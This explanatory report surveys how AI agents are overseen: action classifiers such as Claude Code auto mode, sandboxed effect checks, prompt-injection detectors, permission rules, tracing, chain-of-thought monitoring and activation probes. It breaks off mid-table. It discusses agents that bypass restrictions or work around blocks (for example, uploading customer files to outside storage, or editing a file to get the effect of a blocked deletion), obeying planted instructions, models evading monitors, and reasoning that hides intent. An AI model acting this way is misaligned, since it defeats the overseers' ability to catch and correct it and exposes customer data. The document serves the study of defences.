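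She and her colleagues designed their system for honest misunderstandings, and a planted instruction could be harder to catch. The system accepts an earlier tool result as evidence for a tool call's argument, so a destination copied from an invoice has a traceable source. If the user asked only to reconcile invoices, an upload to that destination should still fail the check on the tool, because uploading doesn't help with the task. But if the user had asked for a backup and the planted line supplied only the destination, the call might pass every check. The reviewer also needs to know which sources the agent may take instructions from, and that invoices are not among them.

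### A reviewer in everyday use

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used a reviewer called auto mode by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files within the project need no review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier before they run. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them.

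The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's reasoning nor the tool results. Anthropic removed the reasoning so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because planted instructions enter through them. The classifier would never receive the planted invoice, but it could still detect that the user hadn't asked for an upload.

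This protection can cause false alarms. If the user did ask for a backup but named no destination, the classifier can't determine whether the destination came from a company settings file or from an invoice. By default it should block the backup in either case, since its rules forbid sending data to a service the user never specified. The company can avoid these false alarms by listing its own storage as trusted.

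*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel "the stale jobs" when some belonged to other people. The table combines its results with Anthropic's.

| Test of auto mode | Size | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's ordinary use | 10,000 calls | Not measured | 0.4% |
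| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 52 actions | 17% | Not measured |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from a much harder set of requests, and Ji and colleagues don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure. The 81% also includes 93 file edits that the classifier never reviewed. For example, when an agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it sometimes edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones.

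In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) probably hasn't approved overwriting the project's history. A provider has a similar problem with authorisation when it can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal.

Most blocks will also be false alarms (about 48 in 49 if 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous). That is tolerable because a block normally disrupts the work only a little. The agent receives the reason and tries another way, and Claude Code stops the agent and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

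People may be worse than Claude Code's auto mode at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each approved or refused a series of commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but real users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get.

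Anthropic also describes a real case much like the workaround. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do.

### One command with many possible effects

A call to "upload" is easy to interpret, but a shell can run almost anything, including the script named "reconcile" that hides an upload.

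*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project the command deletes only the build files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code too, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with the network switched off. It records what the command changed, which sensitive files it read and what it tried to contact. A language model then compares this record with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. AgentSight collects similar records, but only after the action has taken effect.

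The test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task was paired with a safe version that has the same request and command, but in which the command runs harmless code.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
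| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the reviewer more of the conversation made it more likely to judge actions unsafe, but didn't help it recognise the safe twins, because the twins differed in their code. Only observing the effects helped it recognise them. On SABER, a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with 14.8% with the best of six existing systems and 19.7% with no reviewer.

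Caper would expose the upload inside "reconcile", since its report would show the script reading the customer file and trying to connect to the storage service. The report would not show why, so the reviewer would again have to look at the request and the permissions. Wu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt, for example by writing a script that acts harmlessly whenever it detects a sandbox.

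### Reviewing one call or the whole run

Some harm comes only from a combination of calls. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and later sends an email. Either step can be normal, but together they may leak the passwords. A reviewer that receives one call at a time can't connect them.

Reviewing the trajectory after the run ends solves that problem but leaves no chance to intervene, as *PASTABench* (2026) points out. One compromise is to review every call before it runs, along with everything that led up to it. Auto mode does a limited version of this, without the tool results. OpenAI has also moved from judging single actions to monitoring the whole trajectory as it develops, according to *TrajectoryDB* (2026).

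A longer record doesn't always lead to better decisions. In Wu and colleagues' test, moving from the command alone to the full dialogue cut harm by more than half but also caused more of the matched safe cases to be blocked. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to what its classifier read, the classifier did worse on cases where agents exceeded their instructions. It missed the fewest cases when it read only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's own words seem to be the most valuable part of the context.

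A reviewer may fail to connect the steps even when it has the context. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a reviewer that checks each call together with its context. In the paper's analysis of the reviewer's 268 misses, 17.5% were errors about risks that build up over several steps, and another 17.5% were errors about authorisation or privacy boundaries.

### Looking for the planted line

A company can screen every tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it, instead of judging the call. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on simulated tool results from AgentDojo (including email, travel and banking tasks) and τ-bench (customer service), and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with instructions inserted. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. The table shows the share of planted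 instructions caught by some of these detectors and by a general-purpose model that also received the user's request.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta's larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
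| Llama-3.1-8B, given the user's request | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which explains its score on that benchmark. At its normal settings, it classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence, and its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. BIPIA scores would therefore have been a poor basis for a company's choice of detector.

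A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for an agent that makes many calls. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 harmless results would be about 63%. Liu notes that these detection rates are upper bounds because none of the attacks adapted to the detector.

Finding the planted instruction doesn't show that the agent obeyed it, as with a phrase search on the network, so the reviewer still has to compare the instruction with the tool calls that followed.

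### Writing down what is allowed

A reviewer can know what the user asked for and where every argument in the tool call came from, and still not know whether the action was permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates this question with 50 scenarios, each of which combines one fixed operation, such as a refund, with four sets of evidence about permission. The operation is permitted in two of the sets but not in the other two, for example because someone had withdrawn permission. A reviewer that always approved or always refused would get half the cases wrong.

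Two of the eight reviewers tested got all 160 test cases right. One of them, the mid-sized open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, also judged 1,215 further requests taken from real permission software, wrongly approving one and wrongly refusing ten. A reviewer built to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because a forbidden refund doesn't look harmful.

Blocking everything can look like success if nobody counts the legitimate work it stops. In one run, a smaller model let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly refused only 22. The software blocked the other 58 automatically because it couldn't read the model's answers. The model also completed only ten of the 80 permitted operations.

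These results suggest that current models can apply permissions fairly well once someone has written them down, but often nobody has. Kumar and Jha argue that writing these specifications is the least developed part of overseeing AI. They treat it as a separate task from observing agents, enforcing limits, evaluating behaviour and escalating problems to people. They say it lacks a shared vocabulary, design principles, ways to combine different teams' rules, and procedures for changing them. Many companies put rules in the system prompt, where any engineer can edit them.

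In one hypothetical case, a financial firm's assistant drafts emails to clients. A planted paragraph in a news story tells the assistant to recommend an urgent wire transfer, and it does. The logs record everything and the assistant uses only the tool it was given, but nobody had written a rule that it may use news stories in a summary but not take recommendations from them. A similar rule for the invoice agent could let it take amounts and dates from invoices, but never destinations. A rule keeping customer data inside the company would also stop the workaround.

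Kumar and Jha base their argument on their reading of existing systems, without measurements, and they acknowledge that mature permission languages such as Cedar already exist. Some of the requests that Jing and colleagues used came from Cedar, whose own software can evaluate them without a language model. So part of the problem is that companies haven't written rules in these languages for their agents, although Kumar and Jha are right that the languages don't naturally express a rule about what a news story may influence.

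Strict rules can also stop an agent from doing its job. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks every tool call against formal rules. The rules cut the success rate of planted instructions from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of harmless tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the rules let agents read data but not change it. In telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%. The invoice agent probably has to change records to reconcile them, so its rules would have to specify which records it may change.

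### Joining the records

Evidence about a single upload may be spread across the logs of the harness, the provider and the storage service, and the records of the sensor on the machine. Matching these records by time is unreliable when many agents run at once. A better method is to create a random number, called a trace identifier, when the task starts and attach it to every record the task produces.

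OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces, includes conventions for AI that give standard names to details such as the model, the agent, the tool and the identifier of each call. This lets software from different companies read the same trace. Recording prompts and tool arguments is optional because they may be sensitive. A trace can therefore record that the agent called "upload" but leave out the file and the destination.

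A post by practitioners on the website of CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes recording each model call and tool call as a timed entry called a span. A sub-agent's work appears under the span that started it. The team sends its traces in batches so that a fault in the tracing system never delays the agent. This is sensible for debugging but weaker for security, because the agent can keep working while its records are lost.

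A trace identifier links the events of one task, but a company also needs to know which agent acted and who is responsible for it. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes how Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's agents, gives each managed agent an Entra Agent ID. This entry in the company's directory has named owners, a sign-in history and a risk score. When Microsoft's security software raises an alert, staff can look up the agent's owner and ask whether anyone approved the upload.

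For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, the software can also inspect each tool call and block it before it runs. The default rule only records problems, so an administrator has to turn on blocking. Similar protection for Claude Code and Codex on employees' machines was still a test version in November 2026.

### When the work passes to someone else

Suppose the invoice agent delegates the upload to a second agent that manages files, with the instruction "copy customers.csv to storage.example/inbox". The second agent treats this instruction as its user's request. A reviewer that compares the upload with that request will find that they match in all three cases, because the invoice agent did not pass on the original conversation.

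Anthropic found the same problem with Claude Code's sub-agents. Auto mode therefore reviews a task before the main agent delegates it, while the user's words are still available. It reviews the sub-agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case the sub-agent read a planted instruction. This second review can only add a warning, and it comes too late to stop an upload that the checks on individual calls missed.

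If the second agent belongs to another company, even the trace may end there. The invoice agent can send its trace identifier with the request, but the other company may discard it and will probably keep its prompts and logs private anyway. An Entra Agent ID is an entry in one organisation's directory, so an outside service may be unable to look up the agent's owner.

Outside services do get some hints. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic labels its web traffic with names such as "Claude-User". From such a name, the storage service can tell which company's model is probably connecting, but not who deployed the agent, and any program can copy the name. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, linked to information that outsiders could check before dealing with that instance. The storage service could then at least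 find out whom to contact about a suspicious upload.

The second agent's reviewer couldn't tell from an identifier alone whether the upload was allowed. The first company would have to send a record of the permission itself, showing who gave it, which file and destination it covered, and when it expired. Jing and colleagues tested scenarios that included handoffs and withdrawn permissions, and the best models judged them correctly because they had the record.

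## The agent's written reasoning

A tool call records what an agent is about to do, and the reasoning the model writes just before the call often gives the purpose. The invoice agent might write "The user wants an off-site copy of the customer file" in the backup case, "This invoice asks AI systems to copy the file to outside storage" in the planted instruction case, and "The tool rejects files this large, so I'll go through outside storage" in the workaround case. The three uploads are identical, but anyone who read those sentences could tell them apart.

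Models sometimes write down why they are taking an action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that obeyed a planted instruction and wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Network and process logs contain no such direct statement of the reason. But an agent may not write its reason down, or may give one that isn't what drove the action, and the newest models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

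### Why a model writes down a bad reason

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The score usually depends only on the final answer or the result of the task. Training therefore shapes the reasoning only to help reach a good result, and puts much less pressure on it than on the answers to look innocent. Korbak and colleagues compare the reasoning to activations because both can contain an intention that training has taught the model to keep out of its replies. They trust reasoning less when a user has asked an ordinary chat model to think aloud, because that text is part of the reply and training has shaped it to look helpful and harmless.

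A second reason is that on a hard enough task, the model has to use its written reasoning as working memory. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't move from a higher layer back to a lower one, so to build on a finished result, the model has to write it down and read it again. A model with 100 layers can do only about 100 layers' worth of sequential steps before it has to write something. People can normally understand what it writes, because it learned to write from human text.

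Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a mere propensity to think aloud. A person who is told that a file is too large will think of another route in seconds. A model could do the same without writing anything, so whatever the invoice agent writes about its workaround is there out of habit. A model that planned to copy its own weights out of a company unnoticed would probably need much longer planning, and it would have to write some of that down.

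### How a second model reads it

Agents write far more than their users can read. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) cites a researcher who analysed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and concluded that people can't realistically monitor agents without using more AI. The usual monitor is therefore another language model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

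The monitor receives the agent's reasoning, usually with the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and a description of what counts as a problem. It returns a judgement, such as a severity rating with a short explanation. Software can then block the action, have the agent try again or send the run to a person. When trying again takes little time and compute, a monitor can be worth running even if it raises many false alarms.

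However, an agent may persuade a monitor that reads its reasoning, so Claude Code's auto mode leaves the reasoning out. Auto mode can do without it because it mainly judges whether the user authorised an action. A monitor that has to work out which goal the agent was pursuing needs the reasoning much more.

### Legible, faithful and predictive

"Can we trust the reasoning?" can be a question about legibility, faithfulness or prediction, and the answers may differ.

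Reasoning is legible if a reader can understand it. Earlier experiments found that models trained only on results can drift away from readable English. Researchers can test legibility by asking another model to rate how clear and coherent the text is, but a false explanation can also get a high rating.

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the action. Suppose the invoice agent writes "A backup would be sensible here" and uploads the file to the address in the planted line. If deleting the line from the invoice stops the upload, the line drove the action and the explanation was unfaithful. Researchers can also edit the reasoning and check whether the agent acts differently. If it rarely does, the written reasoning may not be what drives its actions. Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 incidents relied on the models' written reasoning, and the company later judged that evidence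 too weak.

A monitor most needs to predict what an agent will do. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition of monitorability based on how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions. Incomplete reasoning can be enough for this. If the model writes "The invoice told me to," the monitor has ample reason to stop the upload, even without knowing why the model obeyed an invoice. Faithful reasoning can also fail to warn a monitor. In the workaround case, the agent might sincerely write that outside storage will solve the problem, and a monitor that doesn't know the company's rules would have no reason to object.

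The same paper distinguishes monitoring for influence, which concerns why a model did something, from monitoring for process, which concerns the steps it took. An agent might need pages of written arithmetic to match a thousand payments to their invoices, yet decide to obey the planted line without writing anything about it. A monitor could then follow every sum and still miss the reason for the upload. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this gap too. Their argument shows that some of the reasoning on a hard task must appear in writing, but the written reasoning could be harmless.

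*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, each with its own indicator. When several indicators show problems at once, monitoring first failed at the earliest unmet condition. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm. This can fail even if the reasoning is perfectly informative, for example because the monitor is too weak or colludes with the agent.

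### Useful but fragile

The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues has around 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. They call the readability of reasoning an opportunity but don't expect it to last by default.

The case for monitoring an agent's written reasoning is mostly practical. Monitors that read reasoning have already caught misbehaviour that action monitors missed. Reasoning can also reveal a bad goal before the model acts on it, or show that the model has realised it is being tested, which would make its good behaviour in the test less reassuring. A reasoning monitor can be worth adding to other safeguards even if it misses some misbehaviour.

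Changes in training or model design could make the agent's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. More RL could make the reasoning less readable, since scoring models on correct answers doesn't reward plain English. Developers could also make it less reliable by grading it directly. A model that loses points for writing "Let's hack" may stop hacking, or it may continue without writing that sentence. Grading only the answers can have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. New designs could also let models reason at length internally, without producing any text.

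*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives another cause, training with a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants. It also lists cases where the reasoning was graded by accident. OpenAI had such accidents with several models in 2026 and found no clear loss of monitorability afterwards, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

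Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less informative during training. Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a ban on grading the reasoning, because some forms of grading might improve safety more than the loss of monitorability reduces it. This is reasonable, but it leaves each developer to judge the trade-off, and a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to decide that the gain outweighs the loss.

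### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each full conversation afterward, including the reasoning and tool calls, and sent the more serious cases for human review. It covered all but about 0.1% of the company's internal coding traffic.

IT Brief Australia reports that the system had run for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and others that nobody had reported.

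The alerts are rare enough for people to review. Even if all 1,000 had been false, the false alarm rate would be at most about one in 10,000 trajectories, roughly a hundredth of the 1% rate in the earlier example. The behavior OpenAI found also resembles the workaround more than the planted instruction. Its agents were sometimes too eager to bypass restrictions in order to finish the user's task, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sign of goals beyond the task.

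None of this gives a miss rate, the share of all misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag. To calculate it, OpenAI would need to know how much misbehaviour there was, including cases that neither the monitor nor the staff noticed. The staff reports are a small second check. If employees had reported 20 cases, chosen at random from all the misbehaviour, and the monitor had flagged all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of cases (at 95% confidence). With 100 such reports, all flagged, the limit would be about 3%. But the reports aren't random, because employees report what they notice. An agent that openly deletes the wrong folder is easier for both a person and a monitor to catch than one that makes a small, plausible change to the code.

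Similarly, the absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor couldn't recognise an agent that did. A scheming agent would be the most likely to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

Deliberate tests can give a miss rate, because the testers know how many tests they ran. A count of alerts includes only the tests that the monitor caught, so the testers also have to report how many it missed. AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for models cheating in its evaluations. It ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, estimated from the results how often the monitor misses a case, and described its later counts as lower bounds. The estimate applies only to misbehaviour like the known cases.

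### Catch rates with and without the reasoning

Controlled experiments avoid the problem, since the researchers decide which runs contain misbehaviour. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluation group METR had agents try to complete a hidden side task while another model monitored them. With GPT-5 as the agent, letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points, so the rate without the reasoning must have been below 50%.

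The gain was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out the incriminating parts. But monitors also caught Sonnet 4.5 very often without seeing any reasoning, so there was less room for improvement. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, which have different consequences for companies that receive only summaries.

METR also compared the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Models with longer time horizons were better at both the side tasks and monitoring. When the monitor couldn't read the reasoning, the ratio between the agent's time horizon and the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent did a side task without being caught. A company that saves money by using an older model to monitor a new one's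 actions should therefore expect to catch less.

When harm is rare, a higher catch rate alone does little to reduce the share of alerts that are false. In the earlier example, with 1 harmful session in 10,000, raising the catch rate from 40% to 90% would only raise the share of real alerts from about 1 in 251 to 1 in 112. The reasoning would help more if it also reduced false alarms, for example by showing that the agent uploaded files because the user had asked for a backup.

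OpenAI's researchers use a measure that takes both kinds of error into account. *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it correctly passes:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it passes no harmless cases, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. This makes it harder to get a good score by flagging indiscriminately. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and passes 99% of harmless ones scores 0.891. One that catches 99% and passes 90% gets the same score, but in the example only about 1 in 1,011 of the second monitor's alerts would be real. The score is a fair way to compare how informative different models' reasoning is, but a company choosing a monitor needs to see the two rates separately.

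OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI has since released data and code from these evaluations. It has also added results to the system cards (the safety reports published with each model) of older models, back to o3, so readers can follow the trend from one model to the next.

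### Hard problems solved without written steps

In May 2026 AISI researchers assessed how long oversight of this kind was likely to last. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on the literature, internal analysis and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They concluded that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. This forecast rested largely on expert judgement, but AISI then tested new models for the properties it had worried about. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

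The clearest result is about how much a model can work out without writing. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier could solve problems rated above about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

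An independent test gave a roughly similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the figure at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15–40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving too few hard ones to find its limit. Astra, released in September 2026, reached this level earlier than the same researchers had predicted. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

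This weakens the argument from necessity, because a model that can do internally what takes a student 40 minutes of thinking needs to write out fewer harmful plans. The figure comes from competition mathematics, so it doesn't carry over directly to planning a data theft. But many harmful actions take far less than 40 minutes of thought, and monitoring them already depended on the model's habit of thinking aloud.

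The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. The Stack quotes OpenAI's explanation that the reasoning is often shorter and leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. It also quotes Korbak, by then at OpenAI, as writing that he was "deeply worried" and that monitoring of reasoning has "no good substitute now". OpenAI told Mills that it hadn't intended Astra to write less. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

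Tests by AISI and OpenAI also found that recent models can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct them to. OpenAI says Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. AISI likewise thinks monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it has found no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

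*Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic. It predicts that reading the agent's reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year this kind of monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI relies on it for. The second prediction is hard to test because OpenAI could change that job, for example by using classifiers that read activations more heavily.

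### What pretraining has to do with it

The decline may be hard to avoid because it appears to come partly from making models better at their most basic task, predicting the next token in a text. Models learn this in pretraining from an enormous amount of text. Developers use perplexity to measure how well a model predicts, and it is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

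OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some architectural changes have the same effect. One plausible explanation for the first result is that predicting text well often takes some calculation. If a textbook prints an answer straight after the problem, a model can predict the answer only by working it out internally.

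draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence and also found a strong correlation. The post asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. It also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its numbers through the same layers several times. Looping would let a model take more steps before it has to write, which is exactly what the 2025 argument depends on it being unable to do. According to Mills, OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique may have made Astra's thoughts less transparent.

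Wang and colleagues studied a second property, controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. Low controllability is good for monitoring, because a model that can't choose what it writes can't easily leave things out. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that controllability was low across leading models. By December, AISI's tests showed that recent models were better at controlling their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that RL and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

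Wang and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies, and neither directly measures whether a monitor would catch anything. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning might still write it out every time. But both proxies suggest that monitoring is getting harder, and every developer wants lower perplexity. Developers can choose not to grade the reasoning, but they are unlikely to choose a worse base model.

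### Training the reasoning to be informative

Some researchers think further training could restore part of what has been lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about what comes next:

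I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output, given the reasoning)

H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose the invoice agent uploads the file in half of its runs. Before reading the agent's reasoning, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will upload the file. The mutual information is one bit if the reasoning always makes clear whether the agent will upload, and zero if the reasoning reads the same either way.

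This method needs no monitor and no examples labelled as good or bad, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe replies from models with undamaged reasoning.

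The researchers had made these models less monitorable on purpose, and Astra's decline seems to have other causes. The reward also doesn't require an agent to explain its intent. "I will now upload the file" predicts the upload perfectly but gives no reason for it. An agent could therefore earn the full reward in this example without saying whether the idea came from the user, the invoice or the file limit.

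### Who can read the reasoning

The provider can read all of its models' reasoning, but most customers can't. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the main providers documented in May 2026.

| Provider | What a customer can read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, and the number of tokens the reasoning used |
| Anthropic | The full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings |
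| Google | The thinking process, shown beside the reply in its Agent Studio console |

Anthropic's most capable models, in the Fable and Mythos families, omit the reasoning by default. Some Anthropic models also determine when and how much they reason, so missing reasoning may mean only that the model didn't write any.

A summary could distinguish the three uploads if it kept the sentence about the invoice or the file limit. But another model writes the summary, and "The agent saved the file and finished the reconciliation" would be accurate but wouldn't help tell the uploads apart. The company that deploys the invoice agent can't check what was left out, even though it is the one that knows whether customer data may leave.

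Giving customers the full text could also destroy the information monitors need. Korbak and colleagues warn that if the public could read models' reasoning, developers would come under pressure to train it to look safe, for legal reasons or to avoid embarrassment. Because of this risk, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against publishing the reasoning.

Outside evaluators depend on what each developer gives them, as METR did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the 2025 paper's request to report monitorability into a filing to the EU AI Office. Officials can learn from such a report how informative a model's reasoning tends to be, but it won't contain what a particular agent wrote before a particular upload.

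## Signals inside the model

A model computes numbers called activations for every token, whether or not it writes down its reasons. If the invoice agent uploads the file without explanation, some of the activations behind the tool call may still depend on whether the idea came from the user, the invoice or the file limit. They are hard to find because a large model produces thousands of activations per token at each layer.

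### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which turns a list of activations into a single score. To build one, researchers collect examples of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest answers, and label them. They run the model on each example and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle. Call this list *h*. A training program then searches for a list of weights *w*, one per activation, and a number *b* that bring this score close to 1 for the dishonest answers and close to 0 for the honest ones:

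score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy model has only two activations, and training gives *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. For a new answer with *h* = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the score is 0.82. For another answer with *h* = (0.5, 1), the sum is −1 and the score is 0.27.

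The last step is to set a threshold. One common method is to score many harmless examples and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed. If that value is 0.9, the probe flags neither answer.

An answer that scores 0.82 can have far less than an 82% chance of being dishonest, because that chance depends on how common dishonest answers are. If half the training examples were dishonest, a dishonest answer is at best about 4.5 times as likely as an honest one to get this score. Where only 1 answer in 10,000 is dishonest, an answer with this score then has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being dishonest.

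Probes take almost no compute to run, but a probe can pick up any difference between its two sets of training examples, which may not be the difference the researchers intended. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a probe's training examples all come from tasks where the model should answer truthfully, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same. The probe could be tracking either one, and nobody would know which until it was used on a task that called for a lie. A probe for planted instructions could have the same problem if all its examples of planted instructions happened to contain an unfamiliar web address.

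### Predicting the next tool call

Some researchers apply probes to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list, called a feature, often corresponds to something a person can name, such as passwords or legal language.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used both tools on agents. They work at the bank Barclays, where a wrong tool call could place a trade. Their probes read two open-weight models just before each step, averaging the activations over the last 32 tokens. One probe predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. The table compares them with plain probes on the raw activations and with a rule that always guesses the most common answer (calculated from the paper's counts).

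| Prediction | Model | Always the same guess | Sparse-feature probe | Plain probe |
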